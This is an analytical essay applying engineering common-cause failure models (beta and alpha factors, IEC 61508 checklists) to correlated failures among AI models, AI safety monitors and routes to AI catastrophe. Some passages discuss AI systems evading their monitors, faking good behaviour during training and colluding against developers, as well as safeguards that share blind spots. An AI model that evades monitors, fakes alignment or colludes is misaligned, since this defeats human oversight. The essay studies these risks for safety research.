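### Identical pumps and unlike routes

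These records cover only components that are similar to one another. The NRC describes a component group as usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment, and O'Connor and Mosleh group only similar components. In their example, two of the three pumps share a maintenance crew and a room with the generators, but the model has no term for a cause that disables a generator and a pump together.

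The NRC's guidelines accept independence as a working assumption for parts that differ. An analyst would normally treat a diesel generator and a battery as independent, apart from dependencies already in the fault tree. Routes to AI catastrophe differ at least as much. A terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus has little in common with a company that loses control of its own system. Applying the rule to the six routes at 20% each would give a 74% chance of catastrophe, but the result would not show whether the routes are independent, because the rule assumes that they are.

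The database can do little to test the rule, because analysts look for shared failures within groups of similar parts. They may be right that different kinds of machines seldom fail together. But the question for AI is whether different routes to catastrophe share a blocking condition, and these records were not designed to find one.

The guidelines make an exception that suits AI better. If two different components contain identical pieces, the analyst should put those pieces in a group of their own. For example, if two pumps differ only in that an electric motor drives one and a steam turbine drives the other, the pump bodies form a group and the drives count as independent. Most routes to AI catastrophe arguably share a piece too, a very capable AI system. Separating it out leads back to explicit modelling of a plateau. Analysts can use records of other pumps for the pump bodies, but they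 have no such records for the AI system.

Engineers are careful about applying failure data to new settings, even when the settings are much more alike than pumps and AI. Ma and colleagues describe models that include shared failures between diesel generators at neighbouring reactors on the same site. The available alpha factors come from failures within single reactors, and using them across reactors raised the concern that the results would be too pessimistic, because the coupling between reactors is probably weaker. Idaho National Laboratory therefore plans to collect failure events site by site.

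The other problem is digital control, because one faulty system could disable many machines with different jobs. Although people often call this a common-cause failure, Ma and colleagues distinguish it from the failure of redundant parts. They say analysts should model it explicitly, as a dependency in the plant's logic. If that is right for a control system that several machines depend on, it is probably also right for a level of AI capability that several routes to catastrophe depend on.

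### No comparable worlds

O'Connor and Mosleh list the assumptions behind the beta-factor, multiple Greek letter and alpha-factor models. The first is that analysts can transfer the ratio of shared to total failures from one setting to another. This is reasonable for pumps, since hundreds of similar pumps have run for decades in similar plants. Estimating such a ratio for routes to AI catastrophe would require records from many worlds that developed advanced AI, showing which routes were blocked and by what, but we can observe only one world, and its outcome isn't known yet.

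More years of observation supply the missing data for pumps, but they would not do so for AI catastrophe, because the facts that would block the routes to it, such as how hard alignment is, stay the same from year to year.

The analogy between redundant nuclear components and AI safeguards fits better. Developers run many copies of similar filters and monitors, and these fail often enough that one could count how many fail on the same input. Impact vectors and causal alpha factors could be used there with little change. The result would measure how often a shared cause defeats several safeguards at once, which is the harmful kind of dependence, but not how often a shared cause blocks several routes to catastrophe.

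### Past technologies as a reference class

The history of earlier technologies might be one substitute for observing other worlds. Most predictions of catastrophe from those technologies have not come true. A researcher could treat each technology as a plant and each predicted disaster as a route, then record which routes were blocked and why.

Molecular nanotechnology would be a natural entry. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described machines that could build copies of themselves from ordinary matter, and warned that they might consume the living world. Nobody has built one, and this plateau also ruled out the weapons that people expected such machines to make. It left open the least demanding route, in which much simpler engineered particles damage people's lungs, because that required no self-copying machines. The plateau blocked two of the three routes, so the impact vector would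 be (0, 0, 1, 0).

The example also shows how much the result depends on the coder's judgment. Lung damage from particles is a harm but hardly a catastrophe. If the coder leaves it out, the list has two routes, and the event counts as complete because the plateau blocked both. Nuclear engineers face a similar choice over setpoint drift, but they have hundreds of other events, so one bad decision affects their estimates less.

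Causes would be harder to assign than they are for pumps. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar agreed on strict precautions for experiments that move genes between organisms, partly because they feared that altered microbes would escape and spread disease. No epidemic from such an experiment is known to have followed. Perhaps the precautions worked, or perhaps the microbes were never as dangerous as people feared. These explanations point to different defeaters, and we can't tell which is right from the absence of an epidemic alone.

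The results would also depend on which entries are chosen. A list of every technology that ever alarmed somebody would be long and would show almost no catastrophes. A list limited to dangers that most experts took seriously would be short, and some of its entries, especially nuclear weapons, are still unresolved. Either list would also be biased towards survival, because nobody would be left to compile it if a technology had killed everyone. The bias is smaller for lesser catastrophes, since survivors could record them.

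Suppose a researcher overcame all this and found 20 comparable technologies, none of which had led to catastrophe. If they were independent and equally dangerous, then at the usual 95% level the record would rule out a risk above about 14% for each. This bound would count against high estimates of AI risk to the extent that AI resembles those technologies. The strongest objection is that AI may not resemble them, since none of them could pursue goals of its own.

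Even then, researchers could learn little about dependence from the record. If each technology had six routes to catastrophe and a 95% chance that all of them were blocked, that figure could come from one common-mode obstacle blocking all six routes, with a 95% chance of holding, or from six independent obstacles, each with a 99.1% chance of holding. Either arrangement would usually produce the same history of alarms without a catastrophe. To tell them apart, a researcher would need cases in which some routes were open and others blocked, and a reliable account of what had blocked them.

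## Experiments on redundant software and AI models

With software, researchers can put the same demand to dozens of redundant parts, count how many fail, and repeat the test a million times, which they can't do with plant records or the history of technology. Since the 1980s they have tested programs that different people wrote for the same job, and more recently AI models. The parts in these experiments back each other up, so shared failures are harmful, as they are for redundant pumps.

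### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Copying a program gives no protection against its bugs, because every copy has them. In *N-version programming*, several teams instead write their own programs from one specification, a computer runs them all on each input, and the majority decides the output. This could greatly reduce failures if the teams' mistakes are independent.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the work with each other. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass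 its own set of 200 random test cases, because a shared set would have filtered out the mistakes the programs had in common.

All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program, which had already run on several million cases.

The programs were good. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs. The individual failure rates also determine how often two or more programs should fail on the same input if their failures are independent:

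P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails).

If the programs had failed independently, more than one would have failed on about 127 of the million inputs. The actual number was 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. The excess is 100.51 standard deviations, where 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

All the common faults that Knight and Leveson found in their first analysis involved programs from both universities, even though the universities were 3,000 miles apart. Some were simple geometry mistakes. One way to test whether three points lie on a line is to measure the angle at one of them, which is 180 degrees if that point is in the middle and zero if it is at an end. More than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time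 the second did.

### The dispute over the result

The main defenders of N-version programming were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students. They objected that Knight and Leveson had measured a "casual programming process", with classroom programmers, a small problem and too little testing. They argued that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment, six programs contained 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

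In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because programs can fail on the same input through different faults, as several of theirs did, and a voting system compares only outputs. Their critics had published no failure rates for the six programs and had not tested for independence. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics did test for independence, on 20 programs, and also rejected it in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

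That account comes from one side of a bitter dispute, but its point about faults and failures is right. The critics could still be right that stricter methods would weaken the dependence, since nobody had run the controlled comparison needed to settle it. The original conclusion was narrower than its critics made it sound. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for this problem, not that redundancy was useless. By the published counts, redundancy was very useful. A majority vote among three programs picked at random from the 27 fails on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with 702 for a single program. If the failures were independent, it would fail on about one.

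### Why some inputs defeat everyone

The students never shared their work, so their failures must have been correlated for some other reason. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) offers one possible explanation. Some inputs are harder than others, so teams can fail on the same inputs without any contact.

Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input. For a fixed input, two randomly chosen programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ². Over all inputs, the chance that both fail is the mean of θ², which exceeds the square of the mean of θ by the variance of θ. The same was true of the two valves that shared an unknown failure rate, except that the average there was over the possible values of the rate.

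If every input had a 1% chance of making a program fail, two programs would fail together on one input in 10,000. If instead 2% of inputs made half of all programs fail and the rest made none fail, each program would still fail 1% of the time, but two programs would fail together on one input in 200, 50 times as often. For Knight and Leveson's programs, squaring the average failure rate gives one joint failure in two million inputs, but a random pair failed together on 13 inputs in a million. Nearly all of that joint failure rate comes from the variance in failure probability across inputs.

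Keeping the teams apart can't remove this kind of dependence, because it comes from the task, but having them use different methods might. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), Littlewood and Miller give each method its own θ. The variance then becomes a covariance, which measures whether the same inputs are hard for both methods. If one method's hard 2% were easy for the other, the two programs would never fail together. *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* applies the idea to a system with one software channel and one hardware channel. It uses the software's average failure probability and the way difficulty varies for the hardware to derive a cautious upper limit on the probability that both fail.

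These models are more useful for explaining dependence than for predicting it. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls the basic model essentially conceptual because its parameters are so difficult to estimate. Estimating θ for one input requires many programs written for the same job, and few projects could afford more than two or three before AI made extra programs cheap.

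### Measuring whether language models err alike

The companies that build language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, compete with each other, so they resemble Knight and Leveson's separate teams in that respect. But they train their models on much of the same text. In 2025, two groups measured how much the models' mistakes overlap. This is difficult to measure because two good models will agree on most questions just by being right.

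In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. Their two main data sets come from multiple-choice tests, one covering 349 models and 12,032 questions, the other 71 models and 14,042 questions.

Each question in the second set has three wrong options, so two models that both answer wrongly would agree a third of the time if they picked at random. They agreed 60% of the time. In the first set, where most questions have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. For the second set, a regression estimates 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate.

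Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, keep all the questions and subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Their starting point is an older measure, *error consistency*. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so their results match on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually match on 91%, they have covered half of the distance from 82% to 100%, and the score is 0.5:

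(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

CAPA, the version that Goel and colleagues propose, changes the older measure in two ways. It counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, and it uses the probabilities that models give to each option instead of only their top answers. The older measure could treat a model that gives an option 51% and one that gives it 49% as disagreeing, although they hardly differ. A CAPA score of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models with the same accuracies would. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy, compared each with models from other developers in its band, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

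Both corrections assume that chance agreement is equally likely on every question. Eckhardt and Lee's argument implies that even models with nothing in common would score above zero, because some questions are hard and some wrong options are tempting. An error in the answer key would also raise the score, since every good model would be marked wrong for giving the same answer. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain why similarity rises with accuracy, though it may well explain part of the overall similarity.

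Anyone who relies on several models at once needs to know how often they fail together, whatever the reason. Neither measure gives that directly. Two models might always choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, but rarely both be wrong on the same question. Kim and colleagues come closer by simulating hiring. Each firm uses a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviews the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. With the models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so not all of these rejections were errors.

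### When every model is wrong

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, counted the questions that every model in a pool got wrong. The pool had 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 got the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems wrong (5.2%), so no method of choosing among their answers could score above 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%.

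Chen then asked whether correlations between pairs of models would have predicted the 5.2%. The ordinary correlation between two models' right and wrong answers depends on how accurate the models are, so Chen used the *tetrachoric* correlation instead. This method assumes that each model has a normally distributed score on every question and answers correctly when the score exceeds a threshold set by the model's accuracy. The tetrachoric correlation is the correlation between two models' scores that reproduces the number of questions both get wrong. It averaged 0.78, and a statistical model based on it predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.1% of the problems, less than half the observed rate. Because all 67 failed on only 17 problems, the ratio of the observed rate to the predicted rate is uncertain, somewhere between 1.7 and 3.4.

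The gap was absent for two models and widened as the pool grew, as expected from the example of routes with equal correlations but different answers. Chen explains the gap by a common shock. With some probability every model gets a question wrong, and otherwise the models err independently. The resulting formula for the all-wrong rate is the exact formula for routes, c + (1 − c)rⁿ, with wrong models in place of blocked routes. Chen uses β for the all-wrong rate itself, which is not the engineers' β.

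How often models fail together also depends on the format of the question. On 130 graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers, the 52 models tested never all missed the same question. Chen then removed the options and had 18 models answer in their own words. On 10 of the 79 questions with complete results, every model was wrong. Guessing explains part of the difference, since 18 models choosing at random among four options would all miss a question only 0.6% of the time. The multiple-choice tests used by Kim's and Goel's groups may therefore hide joint failures that would appear in open-ended work. However, a monitor that must only say "safe" or "unsafe" is also answering a multiple-choice question, so it is hard to tell which format is the better guide to safeguards.

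### From failure counts to a beta factor

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with AI in place of the students. Five coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs on their own, used 23 models to write programs in Python, Rust and Pascal from the original specification. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance cases, and 27 of those made no mistake on a million inputs.

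Two or more of the 48 AI programs failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the 115 expected if failures were independent. The ratio for the students' programs was about 10, so the AI programs look less dependent by this measure. They look more dependent by the beta factor, which is calculated from two published averages, 387.44 failures per million for a single program and 130.99 for a majority vote of three.

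- A majority of three fails when at least two programs fail. In the beta-factor model, a shared cause disables all three, with probability βQₜ.
- Separate failures of two programs add about 3Qₜ², which is less than one in a million here and can be left out.
- So βQₜ is about 131 per million and Qₜ is 387 per million, which makes β about 0.34.

The calculation assumes that the programs are interchangeable, though 27 never failed and one failed 10,469 times. It also assumes that a shared cause never disables just two programs in a trio, which the other published figures contradict. No trio failed on more than 419 inputs, and the average of 131 would result if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419. Most of these failures seem to come from one geometrical mistake. The specification asks for the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes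 through them, which can be larger.

In a random trio, exactly two programs come from those 18 26.5% of the time, and all three do 4.7% of the time. Multiplying by 419 gives 111 double failures and 20 triple failures per million inputs. Every program runs on every input, so the formulas for simultaneous tests apply. The three programs fail 3 × 387 = 1,162 times in total, and 2 × 111 + 3 × 20 = 282 of those failures are shared, so β is 0.24. Triple failures account for 60 of the 282 shared failures, so γ is 0.21.

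The same steps work for the students' programs, because Knight and Leveson published how many inputs caused two programs to fail, how many caused three to fail, and so on up to eight.

| Trios drawn at random | 27 student programs | 48 AI-written programs |
|---|---|---|
| Failures of one program, per million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of a majority of three | 37 | 131 |
| Failures of all three together | 1.1 | 20 |
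| α₂ | 1.7% | 11% |
| α₃ | 0.05% | 2.0% |
| β, counting every shared failure | 0.035 | 0.24 |
| β, fitted to the majority vote | 0.05 | 0.34 |

The AI programs were individually more reliable, but their failures were much more dependent. The count of 429 doesn't reflect this dependence, because an input on which two programs fail counts the same as one on which eighteen fail. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes a measure that would show it, *redundancy effectiveness*, which is the fraction of the improvement expected under independence that voting delivers. For the averages in the table, it is about 95% for the students and 66% for the AI programs.

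When failures are common, the conversion needs the exact formula. In Chen's test of 18 models on 63 hard programming problems, the models were wrong 55% of the time on average, and none of them solved 5 of the problems (7.9%). With c at 0.079 and q at 0.55, r is 0.51, and the chance that all 18 models fail separately is about six in a million. Practically all of the 7.9% is therefore due to the shared cause, which makes β 0.079/0.55, or 0.14. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on only five problems, and Chen's interval for the all-wrong rate would allow a β between about 0.05 and 0.32. A nineteenth model might also solve one of the five, which would lower β.

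### Whether AI has a failure history

*Common Cause Failure*, an online note on the use of AI in nuclear safety, states that the beta-factor, multiple Greek letter and alpha-factor models "have no LLM equivalent" because they rely on records of past failures of similar equipment, and no such records exist for the reasoning errors of large language models (LLMs).

The claim is too strong, because the calculations above are rough equivalents. Researchers don't have to wait decades for AI models to fail, and Chen's reported experiments cost about $270. Analysts have also begun to write models of the right form. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) describes nine AI voters with a hidden shared state that raises or lowers all their error rates at once, much like the shocks in the binomial failure rate model.

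The values measured in these experiments don't carry over to the next case. On the same specification, β was 0.035 for one set of programs and 0.24 for another, and most of the difference came from how many of the programmers, human or AI, made one particular mistake. On the same science questions, the all-wrong rate was zero or 13% depending on the format. Plant engineers can borrow a generic alpha factor because pumps and their duties change slowly, but companies replace AI models within months, so a similar record for AI would mostly describe models no longer in use. Testing each new set of models would solve that, at least where somebody knows the right answers, but nobody knows them for a monitor that looks for a kind of sabotage never seen before.

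Random inputs are also a poor model of an adversary's choices. The demands on a plant's pumps don't depend on the pumps' weaknesses, but an attacker, or an AI system trying to evade its monitors, would look for inputs that defeat every monitor. The rarity of the 419 inputs among a million random ones therefore offers little reassurance against such an opponent.

The note concludes that operators should treat a group of AI agents as a single adviser and rely on human authority as the independent barrier. This caution about the agents is sensible, but the human's independence is also an assumption. Students and AI systems wrote programs from the same specification 40 years apart, and both groups had trouble with its geometry, so a human reviewer may find the same cases hard as the agents do.

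### Shared errors among safeguards and among routes

These results bear on the safeguard correspondence, where a shared cause raises the danger. A developer who has three AI models check the work of a fourth may want to multiply their failure rates to estimate how often all three will miss an error, but the experiments show that this estimate could be badly wrong. Choosing models from different companies helps less than it seems to, and may not help at all if the models share their evidence. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates three AI reviewers voting on a decision. When all three relied on the same corrupted evidence, they approved unsafe decisions 97% of the time, whether or not they ran on different models. With separate sources of evidence, the figure was 7%. These rates follow from assumptions programmed into the simulation, so they illustrate how shared evidence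 can cause joint failures but don't measure how often it does.

The checker can also share blind spots with the system it checks. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%. These tests don't show whether the techniques that developers use to align AI also share blind spots.

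The experiments offer very little evidence on the route correspondence, where a shared cause blocks catastrophe. The closest they come is evidence of a shared inability. If every route needed a step that no AI system could carry out, all the routes would be blocked together, and Chen's 17 unsolved problems show that such gaps existed across 67 models in mid-2026. But Chen tested many models on the same task, whereas the routes involve different tasks, from designing a virus to evading an overseer. Knowing that all the models fail at one of these doesn't show whether they fail at the others. A plateau would also have to stop models that nobody has built yet, and a problem that defeats every current model may be easy for the next generation.

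## Structured judgement: checklists and failure-mode tables

A company that designs a new safety system has to choose a value for β before the system has ever failed. Without records or experiments, engineers rely on structured judgement, which means dividing the question into small parts, giving an opinion on each and combining the opinions by a fixed rule. *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, by Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, found 20 versions of the beta-factor model, nine of which derive β from experts' ratings without failure data. The versions that use data also leave some choices to an expert.

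Anyone estimating how strongly routes to AI catastrophe depend on each other is in the same position as the designer, except that they will never have an operating record to check their estimates against. In the engineering examples that follow, the components back each other up, so a shared cause of failure raises the risk that they all fail.

### Default values

The quickest method is to use an existing average. Jones (2025), in the NASA conference paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, estimates that common-cause failures are typically a tenth of all failures, which would make β roughly 0.1. The generic alpha factors in the three-pump example (0.95, 0.0242 and 0.0258) are more detailed averages, drawn from events at many plants. The analyst uses judgement in deciding whether a new component is similar enough to the recorded ones.

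The NRC's guidelines also offer deliberately rough *screening values*. For a system that needs only one of its three components to work, with the components tested on a staggered schedule, the value is 0.03. The analyst multiplies one component's failure probability by 0.03 and takes the result as the chance that a shared cause stops the system. The value is close to the generic α₃ of 0.0258, rounded up. For pumps that fail 1.65 times in 1,000 demands, it gives 4.95 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 4.27 × 10⁻⁵ from the full calculation.

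The analyst then puts this figure into the model of the whole plant. If the total risk hardly changes, the group needs no further work, because a more careful estimate would probably be lower. If the total risk rises noticeably, the group is worth analysing in detail.

The method relies on a high β being the cautious choice, as it is for pumps. For routes to AI catastrophe, a high β lowers the estimated risk, so the cautious value would be zero. But the estimated risk from the six routes, at 20% each, falls from 74% at β = 0 to 20% at β = 1, so an analyst can't screen the dependence out and has to estimate it.

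### Matching causes to defences

A *cause-defence matrix* is a table used to find which shared causes of failure a system is exposed to. Each row is a cause that could disable several components, each column is a defence, and each cell rates how well that defence works against that cause. If a row has only weak ratings, none of the listed defences works well against that cause.

A defence can act on the root cause or on the coupling factor. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), a study of six oil and gas installations by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, gives examples of both. Sand filters act on a root cause by stopping sand from eroding valves, while moving one of two pressure sensors to another stretch of pipe acts on the coupling factor.

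Using different kinds of device also weakens the coupling, but technicians who look after many types of equipment know each type less well, and Hauge and colleagues warn that this can lead to mistakes.

Their own checklists extend the matrix to produce a β. For each type of equipment, the user rates how relevant the listed causes are and how effective the defences against them are, and these ratings raise or lower an average β. For shutdown valves, which close a pipe in an emergency, design problems have a weight of 45%, the environment 20%, and operation and maintenance 35%. In a simplified example where the average β is 12%, design problems account for 5.4 percentage points. If better design halves that part, β falls to 9.3%.

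The weights are also partly opinion. For these valves, Hauge and colleagues had data on 11 shared failure events and some single failures that might have spread. They describe their weighting as subjective.

### The IEC 61508 checklist

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down a chemical process when the pressure rises too high. Its checklist is probably the best-known way of estimating β from judgement alone. The 2010 edition has 37 yes-or-no questions on topics such as separation, diversity, training and the environment. Each "yes" earns points, and a higher total means a lower β.

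The IEC's 1997 draft of the standard contains the full scoring. These are some of the points for the *logic system*, the electronics that read the sensors and decide whether to act. A "channel" is one of the redundant copies.

| Measure | Points |
|---|---|
| Signal cables of the channels run separately everywhere | 3 |
| Channels are on separate circuit boards | 4 |
| Channels are in separate cabinets | 3 |
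| Channels use different electrical technologies, such as electronics and relays | 7 |
| Designers have training in common-cause failure | 5 |
| Maintenance staff have training in common-cause failure | 5 |
| The system has passed tests for all relevant environmental influences | 20 |

A second table converts the total into β.

| Total points | β for sensors and actuators | β for the logic system |
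|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 10% | 5% |
| From 45 to just under 70 | 5% | 2% |
| From 70 to just under 120 | 2% | 1% |
| At least 120 | 1% | 0.5% |

The checklist can't produce a β above 5% for the logic system or above 10% for sensors and actuators, however bad the design.

One of the draft's worked examples is a system with identical channels. It scores 5 for separation, 3 for diversity and redundancy, 5 for simplicity and experience, 5 for analysis, 6.5 for procedures, 5 for training, 5 for control of the environment and 10 for environmental testing. The total is 44.5, which corresponds to a β of 5% in the draft's conversion table, but the example gives 2%.

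The slip shows how much β depends on the boundaries between the bands. A written rule that nobody may relocate cables meant to be independent earns one point, which would raise the total to 45.5 and cut β from 5% to 2%. The next 24 points would not lower β any further. Rausand and Lundteigen criticise the checklist because a designer who makes one or two improvements usually gets no credit for them.

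Modern electronics can also test themselves many times a minute. This helps against shared causes because they often disable the channels one after another, which gives the system time to detect the first failure and shut down before the last channel goes. The draft therefore splits each question's points into two parts, X for measures that self-testing makes more effective and Y for the rest. For failures that the self-tests can detect, the score is

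X × (Z + 1) + Y,

where Z runs from 0 to 2 depending on how often the tests run and how many failures they catch. In the example X is 21, Y is 23.5 and Z is 2, so the score is 86.5 and β for detectable failures is 1%. If the self-tests catch 99% of dangerous failures, the overall share that hits every channel is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 5%, or about 1%, instead of 5%.

### What the points rest on

The draft states that no data were available to calibrate the method and that its tables are based on engineering judgement. It calls the justification for tying shared failures to random hardware failures "tenuous", though it reports that the two are correlated in practice. Its explanation is that unreliable hardware needs more repairs, and each repair is a chance to introduce the same mistake into several channels.

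It excludes software faults because its drafters did not think it practicable to model them. It therefore does not cover the kind of failure that redundant AI monitors are most likely to share.

Humphreys published a different scoring rule in 1987. The analyst grades eight factors from *a* (worst) to *e* (best). Each grade carries a weight, and β is the sum of the weights divided by 50,000. Each step up in grade cuts a factor's weight to about a quarter of its previous value. With the weights that Rausand and Lundteigen reproduce, β ranges from 0.1% for a system with the best grade on every factor to 30% for one with the worst.

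The weights rise steeply, so a single neglected factor counts heavily. A system with the middle grade on every factor has a β of 1.75%, which rises to 7.4% if its procedures drop to the worst grade. In the IEC checklist, points from other categories can make up for poor procedures, although the draft advises that every category supply at least 5% of the total.

In *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (2024), Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat object that the standard gives no basis for its points, which makes it impossible to add questions consistently. They add 33 questions and use a scoring rule with a ceiling of 10% for a company with a strong safety culture, 20% for a moderate one and 30% for a poor one. A judgement about a company's culture can therefore triple β even if the answers about the equipment stay the same.

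### Checklists against field records

In the 1980s the European Commission's research centre at Ispra, Italy, had several teams analyse common-cause failures in the same reactor system, and their estimates differed considerably. Much of the difference came from the teams' judgements about which shared failures to include and which data to use.

The records that Hauge and colleagues collected show how such differences arise even when everybody agrees on the events. They reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports together with staff from the six installations. Among the level transmitters, which measure how full a tank is, 54 had failed dangerously without any automatic warning. Of these, 41 had failed alone, and the other 13 belonged to three shared events, which disabled nine, two and two transmitters. Hauge and colleagues calculated β in three ways:

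- Dividing the 13 shared failures by all 54 gives 24%.
- Counting each shared event as if it had disabled only two transmitters gives 6 out of 47, or 13%.
- Assuming that the transmitters come in groups of nine, and asking how likely a second one is to fail if a first has failed, gives 18%.

They settled on 15%. The three methods use the same 44 events, but their estimates range from 13% to 24%.

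Designers had been using the industry's 2013 handbook, which gave β values of 5% to 7% for seven types of equipment, based largely on expert judgement and figures from the nuclear industry. Hauge and colleagues suggest new values of 11% to 20%, two to four times as high. All seven new values are above the 10% maximum that the IEC checklist allows for sensors and valves. This comparison is only with the maximum, so it doesn't show how well the checklist ranks installations against each other.

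Some of this excess may arise because they counted a shared failure whenever similar devices failed from the same cause, even if the devices belonged to different systems and did not back each other up. That would overstate β for any single safety function. But the installations had not recognised many of these failures as shared until the review, so ordinary records would have understated β.

Averages also hide large differences between sites. For shutdown valves, β ranged from 5% at one installation to 40% at another. A checklist is meant to predict such differences, but one that caps β at 10% couldn't have predicted the 40%.

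### Seven alignment techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai have produced the closest thing to a cause-defence matrix for AI safety. They consider how seven safety techniques would fare under seven conditions, which they call failure modes. The techniques serve as redundant protections, so a shared failure mode could defeat several of them at once.

Three of the techniques train a system on somebody's judgement of its answers:

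- In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate the answers, and training makes highly rated behaviour more common.
- In *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), another AI system does the rating, guided by written principles.
- In *weak-to-strong generalisation*, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable system, in the hope that the system will end up doing better than its supervisor.

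The other four work differently:

- In *debate*, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
- *Representation engineering* looks inside the system for patterns of activity that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them.
- *Scientist AI* is a proposal to build systems that explain and predict but do not pursue goals.
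- In *iterated amplification*, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and a stronger system learns from the combined result.

The table shows their ratings, with "fails" where a technique is vulnerable to the failure mode and a dash where it is not.

| Failure mode | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
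|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't or can't pay the cost | – | – | – | unclear | – | fails | fails |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | fails | fails | fails | fails | – | unclear | – |
| Systems learn early in training to fake good behaviour | fails | fails | fails | – | fails | – | – |
| AI systems collude | – | fails | fails | fails | – | unclear | – |
| Narrow training on bad behaviour makes a system misbehave broadly | fails | fails | fails | fails | – | – | – |
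| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | fails | fails | fails | fails | – | – | – |
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | – | fails |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical columns. RLHF differs from them only on collusion, because people give the ratings and there is no second AI system to collude with. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap partly to the standard training procedure, the coupling factor noted earlier, and partly to a second coupling factor, the shared assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing one.

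Scientist AI and iterated amplification, the two techniques with the fewest failure modes, share one because both would probably sacrifice so much performance or require so much labour that competing companies would be reluctant to adopt them. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to try them.

Dung and Mai's table rates iterated amplification as vulnerable neither to faked good behaviour nor to collusion, but their text warns that the AI systems working on different subtasks may be prone to both. Counting both would raise the technique's total from two failure modes to four. A later passage also treats early deception as a possible problem for every technique except debate and Scientist AI. The conclusion that iterated amplification has among the fewest failure modes still follows the table. The mismatch is in the October 2025 preprint and remains in the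 proceedings published in July 2026.

The table and text also differ, to a lesser extent, on Scientist AI. The table lists extreme capabilities as "unclear", but the text concludes that they are a failure mode. Anyone calculating with the ratings has to choose between the two.

### Debate and representation engineering together

Dung and Mai's main practical suggestion is to combine debate with representation engineering, because neither is prohibitively expensive and their weaknesses mostly differ. A system that fakes good behaviour might fool representation engineering, but debate could expose it. Representation engineering, unlike debate, doesn't depend on a human judge, the honesty of two debaters or checking being easy. According to the table, the only failure mode that clearly defeats both is good behaviour in training carrying over badly to new situations.

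However, the argument considers the failure modes one at a time, and two of them could occur together. A fault-tree analyst would look for the smallest combinations that defeat both techniques. Bad generalisation is enough by itself, while early deception is enough when combined with any condition that defeats debate, such as collusion. Such pairs may be quite likely, since a system that fakes good behaviour towards its developers would presumably also be willing to collude with another system against them.

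Cost also behaves differently from the other failure modes, because the low cost of representation engineering does not make debate cheaper. If debate proves too expensive, a developer will leave it out, and representation engineering will have to deal with deception without it.

The techniques might also be hard to combine. Dung and Mai know of no demonstration of debate in a highly capable general system, and they call for research on whether it can fit into the standard training procedure. They describe their whole analysis as exploratory and uncertain.

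### From ratings to a beta

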